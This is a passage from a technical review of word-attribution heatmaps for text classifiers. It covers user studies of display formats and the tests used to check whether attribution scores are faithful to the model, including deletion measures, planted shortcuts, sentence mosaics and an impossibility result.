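- **Sentence length:** words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
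- **Order:** ratings increased during the session and were still increasing at the 150th sentence.
- **Sentiment:** strongly positive and strongly negative words got higher ratings than mild ones.
- **Rank:** a word got a lower rating if other words in the sentence were darker, even when its own shade was the same.

The effect of sentiment suggests that people partly rated how important a word seemed to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. Others treated a very pale colour as no colour, although the word's score differed only slightly from its neighbours' scores.

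Judging a word's colour by its rank within the text is a mistake only when texts share a colour scale. When each text has its own scale, colours show only how the words in that text compare, so judging them by rank is correct. On a shared scale, the same shade should mean the same score in every text, and readers who compare words within each text lose some of that benefit.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who saw German sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. In a third study, 60 new participants rated English review sentences with real scores from integrated gradients. The table shows which irrelevant factors had a statistically significant effect on ordinary heatmaps:

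| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| Order in the session | yes | yes | no |
| Rank within the sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Sentiment of the word | yes | not tested | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
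| Grammatical role | no | yes | no |

Only word length mattered in all three studies. Some of the differences between the studies have plausible explanations. German capitalises every noun, and numbers and dates may seem more important for checking facts than for judging sentiment. Each participant in the third study also saw only 50 sentences as ordinary heatmaps, which left less time for ratings to drift.

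### Bars and corrected colours

The third study also tested two alternatives to the ordinary heatmap. One was a bar chart above the text, with a fixed scale from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The other was a heatmap with adjusted colours. The researchers used the first study's data to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the overrated words paler and the underrated words darker.

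The bars removed the effect of word length, probably because every word gets a bar of the same width. The corrected colours replaced it with a different length effect that Schuff and colleagues consider equally distorting, but they removed the drift during the session, which the bars did not. Most of the other effects remained with both displays, including the effect of rank, which the researchers had expected the bars' fixed axis to reduce.

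Bars avoid two problems with colour correction. Even if the correction worked perfectly, two words with the same score could get different shades, so no legend could translate a colour back into a score. The correction also depends on the readers and texts used to estimate it.

However, people may not like attention weights shown as bars. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to sort 200 research articles each by study design. Some abstracts had no highlighting. In the others, the system showed the attention weights of XLNet, a transformer, as background colour, as the darkness of the letters, or as a horizontal bar under each word.

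The experts rated the helpfulness of the highlighted words on a scale from 1 to 5. For systematic reviews, background colour averaged 2.58 and bars 1.75. For randomised trials, the darkness of the letters averaged 2.34 and bars 1.62. Bars also scored lowest for the other two types of study. On a standard workload questionnaire, the experts reported the least effort with background colour, the most frustration with bars and the least frustration with plain text.

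Schuff and colleagues tested how the display affected people's reading of a score, while Carvallo and colleagues asked whether the display felt helpful. The first study also placed its bars in a separate area above sentences of at most 11 tokens, whereas the second placed them underneath the words of whole abstracts. Bars may therefore be a good way to read a few scores accurately but a poor way to scan a page. The second study included only five experts, too few to be sure.

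The experts did not rate any form of highlighting highly. All forms scored far below the model's predicted probability, which averaged more than 4 out of 5. The weak ratings may reflect problems with attention weights more than with heatmaps.

### The influence of neighbouring words

Heatmaps colour words one at a time, but people read phrases, so Jacovi and colleagues tested whether the colour of one word affects how people judge the word beside it. In both experiments, they used 150 Wikipedia sentences, described the model as a fact-checker and asked the same question about a single word. The 64 participants in the first experiment saw random scores, and the 36 in the second saw SHAP scores for BART-Large-MNLI.

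The researchers counted two neighbouring words as a phrase if they formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often, as in "ice hockey". When the scores were random, the perceived importance of a medium-shaded word shifted towards the shade of its left neighbour if the two formed a phrase, so a dark "New" would make "York" seem more important. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a dark one made the rated word seem less important. The right neighbour within a phrase had no significant effect.

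The pattern was different for SHAP scores, where only the right neighbour within a phrase had a significant effect. Ratings of low-scoring words moved towards the neighbour's score, while ratings of medium-scoring words moved away from it. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the SHAP scores of adjacent words depend on each other, whereas random scores do not. The second group was also smaller, which makes weak effects harder to detect. The researchers describe the study as a proof of existence. It supports the conclusion that neighbours can change how people read a score, but it does not provide a rule for predicting the change.

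Word length and order in the session affected the ratings in both experiments, as in Schuff and colleagues' first two studies. Sentence length had no significant effect in either experiment.

One response is to score and colour phrases as units. *CafGa* lets users choose which words to group. In "The film was not good", removing "not good" as a unit changes the logit from −1.5 to 0, so the phrase scores −1.5. Shapley values give the phrase the same score, because the interaction of −3 lies within the unit and doesn't have to be divided between the two words. However, the heatmap no longer shows that "good" would raise the logit in a review without "not".

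### Describing the scores in words

Another option is to replace the colours with a sentence. For "The film was not good", the sentence could be "The word 'not' lowered the score most, and 'good' raised it slightly." *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps with two kinds of description. In one, a program inserted the highest-scoring words and phrases into fixed templates. In the other, GPT-3.5 received the text with a score after each word and wrote an explanation.

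A description has to leave out most words, so Feldhus and colleagues define its coverage:

coverage = (sum of the absolute scores of the words it mentions) / (sum of the absolute scores of all words)

With the example's Shapley values, a sentence that mentions only "not" has a coverage of 2.0/2.5 = 80%. Low coverage shows the reader that much of the explanation is missing.

The study used integrated gradients to explain two BERT classifiers, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that sorted news articles into four topics. Ten participants with a background in computational linguistics saw each text with one kind of explanation and guessed the model's output. They also rated how easy the explanation was to understand, from 1 to 7.

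| Display | Correct guesses, film reviews | Correct guesses, news | Ease, film reviews | Ease, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 79.8% | 4.35 | 5.02 |
| Template | 87.5% | 79.5% | 4.67 | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.1% | 77.6% | 5.88 | 5.77 |

Participants found the GPT-3.5 descriptions easiest to understand for both kinds of text, but these descriptions led to the fewest correct guesses on news. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that templates are slightly easier to understand than heatmaps. This holds for the film reviews, but participants found heatmaps slightly easier to understand on news.

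Accuracy was high partly because participants could read the text and the classifiers were usually right. The classifiers' mistakes are more informative, since anyone who guessed the true label would get all of them wrong. On the misclassified film reviews, participants guessed the model's output correctly 74.5% of the time with heatmaps, 63.9% with templates and 84.7% with GPT-3.5. Heatmaps therefore seem to help people predict a model's errors, at least when the readers know something about language technology.

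GPT-3.5's success is harder to interpret because the model had access to the classifier's predicted label. Feldhus and colleagues deleted that label and close synonyms from the descriptions, but the remaining wording could still have suggested it. For example, a comment that certain words express positive emotions makes the label fairly obvious.

The descriptions also contained errors. In one, GPT-3.5 turned "good premise" into "bad premise". It often passed over high-scoring function words in favour of words that made a better story. It interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5% of the film-review descriptions, apparently because it confused a negative score with negative sentiment. These results come from a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. A template avoids these mistakes because it only copies existing words and scores.

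In a larger study with 166 participants, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*) compared two ways of explaining a fake-review classifier, word highlighting based on layer-wise relevance propagation and explanations written by a language model. Participants found the written explanations easier to understand, more satisfying, more trustworthy, more persuasive and more helpful for making decisions.

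The researchers interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, then designed the prompts for these explanations around the answers, such as whether a review describes a real experience in detail. Because the explanations were not translations of the scores, the ratings are evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness, and greater trust could do harm if an explanation is wrong.

Fake reviews are also a hard case for word highlighting because they use much the same vocabulary as genuine ones, so the highlighted words often mean little to a reader. Naveed and colleagues accept that highlighting works better for tasks such as sentiment analysis, where particular words indicate the class, and they do not claim that written explanations are better in general.

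### Whether people find the explanations useful

In *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) had 800 crowdworkers evaluate seven scoring methods on two datasets. They compared the results with automated tests and found that the methods perform notably differently on text than on images. A method's success on images is therefore weak evidence that its heatmaps will work for text.

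*Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) compared local and global explanations of a film-review classifier in a study with experts and non-experts. Participants found the global explanations more satisfying and trustworthy, but less practical than the local ones. The classifier was a linear model based on word counts. Global explanations are easier to produce for such a model than for a neural network, because a word's weight is the same in every text.

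### Choosing a display

For a short text where each word's score matters, the evidence supports using bars in a separate strip with a fixed axis, the only display tested here that removed the effect of word length. For long documents, background colour is the better choice because the medical experts found it less tiring than bars. Bars or colours should use the same scale across texts that readers will compare.

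Exact numbers suit analysts more than general readers. Participants in the study by Feldhus and colleagues mostly disagreed that numeric scores in a description would be useful, with average ratings of 2.4 to 2.6 out of 5. A reasonable compromise for a general audience is a heatmap with the predicted probability above it and one template sentence below it that lists the most important words and whether each raised or lowered that probability. If a language model writes the sentence, a program should check that the words occur in the text and that their stated directions are correct.

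If the scoring method allows it, each common phrase or negation should get a single score and colour, because people read its words together and it is hard to divide the effect of their interaction between them. None of these studies tested whether this helps people read heatmaps more accurately.

People who will audit many outputs need practice before their judgements are used. In the German study, ratings levelled off after about half of the 150 sentences, while the English ratings had not done so by the end. A short tutorial with two or three examples is therefore unlikely to be enough.

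Some common design choices, such as red for positive scores and blue for negative ones, have little direct evidence behind them. The studies by Schuff and colleagues used a single colour, so they do not show how well people read two-colour heatmaps. Anyone who designs such a heatmap can run a small version of the same experiment by assigning random scores to real texts and asking the intended readers to judge the direction and strength of particular words. If the answers vary with word length or with the reader's own opinion of the text, the display needs changing, even if people say it is helpful.

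## Testing whether the scores match the model

A heatmap can mislead readers about the model if its scores are wrong, even when they read it correctly. To check the scores, researchers delete the highest-scoring words and measure how the model's output changes, or they build texts in which they already know where the evidence is.

### Deletion tests

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Agreement with those passages measures plausibility. For faithfulness, they proposed two deletion measures:

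comprehensiveness = *p*(full text) − *p*(text without the top words)

sufficiency = *p*(full text) − *p*(top words alone)

Here *p* is the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text. As in the earlier tests of LTP, comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) averages each measure over four cut-offs. It removes the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens for comprehensiveness, and keeps only those tokens for sufficiency.

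The review model gives "The film was not good" a 0.82 probability of being negative. The table shows the two measures for three choices of top words.

| Top words | "Negative" without them | Comprehensiveness | "Negative" with them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| not, good | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0 |
| not, film | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.20 |

Leave-one-out and Shapley values both rank "not" first, so they get the same comprehensiveness (0.70) and sufficiency (0.20) when only the top word is tested. The test cannot detect that the two methods give "good" opposite signs, with a leave-one-out score of −1.0 and a Shapley value of +0.5.

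Testing the top two words may not help. If the software ranks words by the absolute size of their scores, "good" comes second for both methods and the results are still identical. If it ranks words by how much they support "negative", "good" comes second under leave-one-out but last under Shapley values, behind words like "film" that have no effect. The results then differ, but they don't show which method is right, because the Shapley ranking has better comprehensiveness (0.70 against 0.32) and the leave-one-out ranking has better sufficiency (0 against 0.20).

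Repeated words can also make comprehensiveness misleading. In "The film was good, really good", Shapley values give each "good" a sensible score of +1. Deleting one "good" leaves the probability of "positive" at 0.88, so comprehensiveness is 0. Deleting both gives a comprehensiveness of 0.38.

Deletion tests also favour scoring methods that resemble them. Leave-one-out scores for the probability are exactly what the test measures when it removes one word, so no other method can get better comprehensiveness at that cut-off. Hase and colleagues searched directly for the sets of words with the best test results. They compared several methods with random search, which tries random sets and keeps the best one, and gave every method the same amount of computation. Of these methods, which included LIME and integrated gradients, only their own, parallel local search, consistently beat random search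 across six datasets. Direct search is therefore a better choice than a heatmap for someone who only wants the words whose removal changes the output most, but it doesn't show the direction or size of each word's effect.

### The off-distribution objection

A review with half its words missing is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything the model saw in training. The usual objection is that the output could fall because the text is odd, not because information was lost. Hase and colleagues reject this version of the objection. They argue that, for a particular trained model, replacing the words undoubtedly caused the change in output.

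They object that the result depends on things nobody expects an explanation to depend on. In their example, BERT is trained to classify single words as positive or negative. A word's score is the model's output for that word minus its output for a mask in its place. The training data contained no masks, so the output for the mask depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights. Suppose the model gives "good" a 0.90 probability of being positive. If one training run gives the mask 0.50, "good" scores +0.40, and if another gives it 0.95, "good" scores −0.05, even though both runs may have learned exactly the same thing about the word. The same accidents affect the deletion measures, which also use masked text.

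Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words, including deletion, masks, zero vectors and changes to the attention mask. Some produced less unfamiliar inputs than others, but changing the training worked much better. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label that kept only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. The resulting models lost an average of 0.7 points of accuracy over the six datasets but handled incomplete texts much better. Their results on the deletion measures also differed drastically from those of ordinary models, which is a reason to doubt the ordinary models' deletion scores.

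This training also changes the effect of masking a word. A masked copy keeps the original label even when the mask hides every useful word. If 70% of the training reviews are positive, a model given only "The film was" and two masks learns to predict a 0.70 probability of a positive review, which is a logit of 0.85. The scores then measure how far a word moves the prediction from that average. The average is a reasonable baseline, but it differs from the logit of 0 in the review example.

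Another drawback is that the scores explain the retrained model, so a company can't use them to draw certain conclusions about a classifier it has already deployed. Hase and colleagues discuss two alternatives with similar limits. ROAR removes words before training and can only evaluate large sets of explanations together. EVAL-X trains a separate model for the evaluation, which may not behave like the model that needs explaining.

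### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, split faithfulness into two conditions that a developer can check. Agreement means that the scores predict what happens when someone changes the input:

|actual change in the logit − change predicted from the scores| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the largest acceptable error. Validity means that the training prepared the model for the changed inputs. They say that gradients fail on agreement, because a slope may not predict the effect of removing a whole word, and that methods with an unfamiliar reference input fail on validity.

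Agreement depends on which changes count. For "The film was not good", the predictions are:

| Words removed | Actual change in the logit | Predicted by leave-one-out | Predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| not | +3.5 | +3.5 | +2.0 |
| both | +1.5 | +4.5 | +1.5 |

Leave-one-out is exact for single words but wrong by 3 for the pair. Shapley values are exact for the pair but wrong by 1.5 for each single word. No pair of scores can bring all three errors below 1, because the single changes add up to 4.5, which is 3 more than the joint change, so the errors must total at least 3. The scores with the smallest maximum error are 0 for "good" and −2.5 for "not". LIME gives the same scores when the text without either word has a weight of 1/3.

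This condition detects the disagreement about "good" that the top-one deletion test missed, because it compares the scores with the changes, including their signs. It takes no more computation, so there is little reason to test only the ranking.

Madsen and colleagues rely on the model's training to make masking valid. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to restore masked tokens. The share of masked tokens varies during training from none to all, so the model has learned to treat a mask as missing information. They compute each token's leave-one-out score by replacing the token with a mask and measuring the change in the model's output. Masking a single token therefore matches its score by definition, and the scores can only be tested by masking several tokens at once.

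Madsen and colleagues recommend building this in from the start of training, and say that further training of an existing model gives weaker guarantees. The loss in performance is hard to judge from the developer's own figures, which put Steerling-8B within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Validity also doesn't remove the interaction between "not" and "good", so the two methods still disagree even though the review model's outputs are all meaningful.

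### Keeping the same number of words

Another way to reduce the off-distribution problem is to treat scores as probabilities instead of deleting the top words outright. A soft deletion test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, which must be between 0 and 1, and replaces the embeddings of the other words with zero vectors. A second version removes each word with that probability. The test then measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change.

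*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out a flaw in this test. A method that gives words higher scores keeps more of them, so it can do well because the model sees more of the text. On IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept an average of 80 words and got 0.132 on the keeping test, while integrated gradients kept an average of 18 and got 0.089.

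Huang and Chan therefore hold the expected share of kept words constant. They raise every score to a power α, chosen separately for each text and method so that

(*s*₁^α + *s*₂^α + … + *sₘ*^α) / *m* = π

where *m* is the number of words and π is the target share. Suppose one method scores two words 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.81 and 0.01. The second pair is the square of the first, so the methods differ only in scale. Without the correction, they keep 1.0 and 0.82 words on average. With it, their results are identical.

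If *D* is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities on the changed and the original text, the two measures are

keeping score = max(0, *D*(all words removed) − *D*(important words kept)) / *D*(all words removed)

removing score = *D*(important words removed) / *D*(all words removed)

Higher is better for both. Huang and Chan calculated them for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random samples each, and took the area under the curve. They used Llama and Mistral-7B-Instruct on three classification datasets and two datasets of open-ended answers. The table averages the results over both models and all five datasets.

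| Method | Keeping | Removing |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Gradient | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Gradient times input | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Value zeroing | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| ReAGent | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.47 | 0.72 |

DeepLIFT passes back differences between the real input and a reference input. Value zeroing zeroes one token's representation at a time, and ReAGent uses a second language model to propose replacement words. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention.

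On the keeping test, most methods clearly beat random scores but hardly differ from one another. On the removing test, attention and value zeroing do no better than random scores. Even on the keeping test, for film-review sentences with Llama, most methods beat random scores only when between about 50% and 65% of the words were kept. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs that much context to do the task or whether the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. Either way, the experiment gives little support to heatmaps that show only a handful of words.

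Grad-ELLM's lead on the removing test is fragile because it depends heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions where one of the two models produced values of up to 2.40. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM comes fourth for that model. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan also tuned the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines, using its results on these same measures, while most of the other methods ran with default settings.

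The correction makes the comparison fairer, but zero vectors are still unfamiliar input, as Huang and Chan acknowledge. This test can't detect the disagreement about "good" either, because a probability has no sign.

### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can avoid deletion by making the right answer known in advance. One way is to plant a shortcut, as Bastings, Ebert and colleagues proposed in *Will you find these shortcuts?* (2021). The basic procedure has four steps:

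1. Insert an invented word into some of the training texts and give all of those texts the same label.
2. Train the model.
3. Add the word to new texts and confirm that the predictions follow it.
4. Count how often the heatmap ranks the word first.

The third step is essential. Without it, a heatmap that shows the word as unimportant might be right, because the model might not have learned the shortcut.

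Suppose after such training the review model adds 6 to the logit whenever a review contains "zorp". "The film was not good zorp" then has a logit of 4.5. Leave-one-out, Shapley values, gradient times input and integrated gradients all give "zorp" a score of +6, because it doesn't interact with any other word. All four methods therefore pass the test, even though they give "good" different scores.

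A harder test plants a pair of words, "zorp" and "blick", and the model adds 6 only when both appear. Leave-one-out gives each word +6, and Shapley values give each +3. Both methods pass again because they rank the two invented words above "not" and "good". Planted pairs can show whether a method finds an interaction, but not whether it divides the effect sensibly between the words.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it. A method that misses a word known to decide the output is a poor choice for finding real shortcuts, such as the "Posting" header that identified the atheist newsgroup in the LIME study. A method that passes may still miss real shortcuts, because a planted word is usually a stronger and simpler clue than anything in natural text. The test also needs a specially trained model, so it evaluates the method on a related model rather than the one people want to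 understand.

### Hybrid documents

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, tested explanation methods on ordinary models. They shuffled the sentences of a test set, joined them in groups of ten and had a network classify each hybrid document. If the network classifies a document as "electronics", the evidence should be in the sentences that came from electronics posts. An explanation method gets a point if the word it scores highest is in one of those sentences.

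Poerner and colleagues tested five networks, four recurrent or partly recurrent and one convolutional, on Yelp reviews and on newsgroup posts about 20 topics. The table shows the lowest and highest share of points across the five networks, using scores for the logit.

| Method | Yelp reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.66–0.70 | 0.19–0.22 |
| Norm of the gradient | 0.61–0.70 | 0.25–0.79 |
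| Gradient times input | 0.77–0.88 | 0.59–0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.84–0.90 | 0.60–0.89 |
| Leave-one-out, by deletion | 0.61–0.87 | 0.54–0.82 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.84–0.92 | 0.79–0.89 |
| LIMSSE | 0.91–0.94 | 0.83–0.89 |

LIMSSE, a version of LIME by Poerner and colleagues, runs the network on sequences of one to six consecutive words from the text. The random baseline is high for Yelp because it has only two classes, so many of the ten sentences have the right label. A score of 0.70 is therefore no better than picking a word at random. The gradient norm does no better than that on Yelp, probably because it cannot distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

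Poerner and colleagues also ran a test that needs no artificial texts. A network reads the start of a sentence and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, and the highest-scoring word should be the verb's subject. When the network was right, relevance propagation scored the subject highest in 86% to 91% of cases. LIMSSE did so in only 62% to 67%, about the same as always choosing the word just before the verb. A run of six words often leaves out either the subject or the words that show it is the subject. LIMSSE was the best method for finding topic words but did poorly on grammar, so a developer should choose a test that resembles the task.

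The answers these tests treat as correct are right only on average. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a good clue to a plural verb although it isn't a noun. Poerner and colleagues advise against taking the absolute percentages too seriously, but consider them good enough for comparisons. The tests check only the highest-scoring word, so the rest of the heatmap could be wrong. The networks tested also predate transformers.

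### Sentence mosaics

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, score the whole heatmap instead of its top word. They build a mosaic of two or four texts, half of them from the class to be explained and half from other classes, in random order with separator tokens between them. Positive scores should fall in the target class's texts and negative scores in the others:

TextFocus = (positive scores in target texts + negative scores in other texts) / all scores

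The formula takes the absolute value of each score, divides it by the length of the text, and adds up the results. A perfect heatmap gets 1 and a random one gets about 0.5.

Unlike the top-one deletion test, TextFocus takes account of the scores' signs. For example, suppose the class to explain is "positive" and the mosaic is "The film was good. The film was not fun." The review model finds both "good" and "not", so the logit is −1.5, with the usual scores for the two words. The Shapley values are positive in the positive sentence and negative in the negative one, which gives a TextFocus of 1. Leave-one-out gives "good" a negative score in the positive sentence, and its TextFocus is 0.74.

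Yet leave-one-out is right about this text, because deleting "good" would raise the logit from −1.5 to −0.5. The mosaic puts a "not" from one review next to a "good" from another, and the two words interact in the model. The lower score comes from TextFocus's assumption that evidence stays in its own sentence. Mariotti and colleagues found no significant change in the results when they swapped the order of the sentences, but that does not rule out interactions that are the same in either order.

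They tested six methods on three classifiers based on DistilBERT, a small transformer:

| Method | Film-review sentences | IMDb reviews | Emotions in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 each | about 0.5 each | about 0.5 each |

Mariotti and colleagues gave the classifier random weights. The average TextFocus for integrated gradients fell from 0.91 to 0.51, so the high scores depend on what the model has learned rather than on how the mosaics are built.

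DeepLIFT's poor result conflicts with its result on the hybrid documents, where it scored between 0.85 and 0.94 on Yelp and was among the best methods. Poerner and colleagues used older networks, a zero vector as the reference input and only the top word, while Mariotti and colleagues used a transformer, a mask token and every word. We can't tell from these results which difference matters, so a ranking of methods on one kind of network is weak evidence about their ranking on another.

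Mosaics also use only texts that the model classifies correctly. This makes the known answer more reliable but leaves out the model's mistakes, which are often the cases people most want to explain. Mixed reviews are also a problem, because the test counts criticism inside a positive review as misplaced evidence even when the heatmap correctly highlights it.

### When methods agree with one another

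It is risky to trust scores because several methods agree on them, as people often do when they have no known answer to check against. In the review example, "The film was not good", gradient times input agrees exactly with leave-one-out, and integrated gradients agrees exactly with Shapley values, but the two pairs disagree on the sign of the score for "good". A third method from either family would break the tie without adding any information, because its agreement would come from shared mathematics.

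Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) published evidence of this problem in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They scored internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small rather than words. To get these features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features, and used three methods to score each feature's effect on the probe.

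To measure each feature's real effect, Xie and Al-Moubayed strengthened one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". They then compared the rankings of 116 features. The correlations can range from −1 to 1, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| Method | Size of the score and size of the effect | Sign of the score and direction of the effect |
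|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the measured effects, and only the two values of 0.28 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence of faithfulness.

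The conclusion is sound, but the experiment may exaggerate the methods' failure because it compares scores that explain the probe with effects that come from GPT-2. A method could describe the probe perfectly and still do badly if the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently.

The signs of the average scores are also unreliable, which is easiest to see in a second version of the experiment that used a linear probe. A feature's average score in that version is its weight in the probe multiplied by the difference between its average activity in two random samples of sentences. If the weight is +2 and the averages are 0.49 and 0.50, the score is −0.02, although the feature raises the probe's output. The sign therefore depends mostly on chance. The weights correlated at 0.41 with the direction of the effects, while the average scores correlated at −0.05. Scores for single sentences also predicted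 direction better than average scores did, although their correlations were only about 0.1, so part of the failure comes from averaging.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested the scores on edits with a known effect. When they added a short clause such as "it was" followed by a sentiment word, the scores had a reliability of 0.79 in picking out the features whose activity had changed, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the reliability was 0.52. A heatmap has a similar limitation because it can't colour a word that isn't in the text. All these results come from one layer of one small model on one task, and a comparable experiment on words is needed to show how far they apply to heatmaps.

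Disagreement between methods is often more useful than agreement. When two methods give a word scores with opposite signs, the word probably interacts with others, or one of the methods has fed the model unfamiliar text. Disagreement can also reveal that a model's gradients have been manipulated. But contradictory scores don't always mean that a method is wrong. Madsen and colleagues note that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can produce contradictory scores for the same input, so heatmaps may change after retraining even if they are all faithful.

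### What scores alone cannot show

Better methods won't remove every ambiguity. Consider a second review model with the logit 0.5*g* − 2*n*, where *g* and *n* again stand for "good" and "not". For "The film was not good", this model and the original give:

| | Original model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the review | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Logit without either word | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of "good" | +0.5 | +0.5 |
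| Shapley value of "not" | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Logit without "good" | −0.5 | −2.0 |

The two models' heatmaps are identical, and so are those from integrated gradients. But deleting "good" raises the original model's logit by 1.0 and lowers the second model's by 0.5. Anyone who uses only the heatmap to predict whether the logit will rise or fall must give the same answer for both models and will be wrong about one of them.

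Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved an impossibility theorem about this kind of inference. A small version of the argument needs only one feature, the number of times that "good" appears in a review. Suppose two models give these logits:

| Number of "good"s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

For a review containing "good" twice, both models output a logit of 2, and without the word they output 0. Any method whose scores add up to this difference must give "good" a total score of +2 in both models. Yet a third "good" would raise model A's logit and lower model B's. Because the scores are identical, any rule for predicting the change from the score will predict a rise equally often for both models. Its true positive rate therefore equals its false positive rate, which is no better than random guessing.

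The argument rests on three assumptions:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the whole difference in output, which is the local accuracy of Shapley values under another name.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a sum of parts, its scores are the sums of the parts' scores, and a part gives no score to features it ignores. This extends the argument to longer texts, because adding the same terms for other words to both models changes both sets of scores equally.
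- **A wide range of possible models:** nothing known about the model rules out either A or B.

Shapley values and integrated gradients meet the first two conditions, and neural networks are flexible enough to meet the third. When all three hold, the scores alone cannot show how the output would respond to a change in the text. More samples or a more exact calculation would not help, because the scores in the example are already exact.

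The argument concerns the worst case, so some heatmaps can still be useful. Integrated gradients placed most of its scores in the right sentences of the mosaics, which suggests that many trained classifiers behave more like model A than model B on such texts. Knowing something about the model can also rule out the bad cases. If an extra "good" can never lower the logit, model B is impossible and we can trust the sign of the score.

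The argument also doesn't apply to direct tests. Someone who wants to know what would happen without "good" can delete it and run the model again, as long as the model handles the shortened text sensibly. For a twenty-word review, testing each word and each pair of words takes 211 model calls, compared with more than a million for every possible subset.

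## Combining scores from many texts into a global ranking

A person can check a few dozen heatmaps, but a classifier may process millions of reviews. To summarise its behaviour, analysts compute attribution scores for every text in a sample and combine each word's scores into one number. They usually draw these numbers as a bar chart with the most important word at the top. Even when every local score is correct, the order of the bars depends on the rule used to combine the scores.

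### Sums, means and absolute values

Suppose the review model processes ten reviews. Eight read "The film was good" and two read "The film was not good". The leave-one-out score of "good" is +2 in the first eight and −1 in the other two, while "not" scores −3.5 in both of its reviews. Four common rules give these results:

| Rule | "good" | "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | +14 | −7 |
| Mean over the reviews that contain the word | +1.4 | −3.5 |
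| Mean absolute value over the reviews that contain the word | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Mean absolute value over all ten reviews | 1.8 | 0.7 |

The last two rules both use "mean absolute value", but they rank a different word higher. Averaging over all ten reviews counts an absent word as 0. Because it divides every word's total by ten, it ranks words in the same order as a sum of absolute values. This is the usual rule for SHAP. The software company H2O, for example, defines global Shapley values this way in *Understanding the Model Interpretation Page*, part of the manual for its program Driverless AI.

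The mean of +1.4 matches neither of the word's scores. The gap between 1.4 and the mean absolute score of 1.8 shows that the scores have mixed signs, because the two numbers are equal only when all the scores have the same sign. A chart of absolute values alone doesn't show this. *φ-Table* (2025) notes that global SHAP results commonly appear as a ranking by size, without a statistical summary of direction, uncertainty, fidelity or stability.

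The scoring method can also hide that a word's effect changes direction between texts. The Shapley value of "good" is +2 in the eight reviews without "not" and +0.5 in the two with it, so the mean and the mean absolute value are both 1.7. A reader would conclude that "good" always raises the logit, although deleting it from "The film was not good" raises the logit.

### Frequent words and rare words

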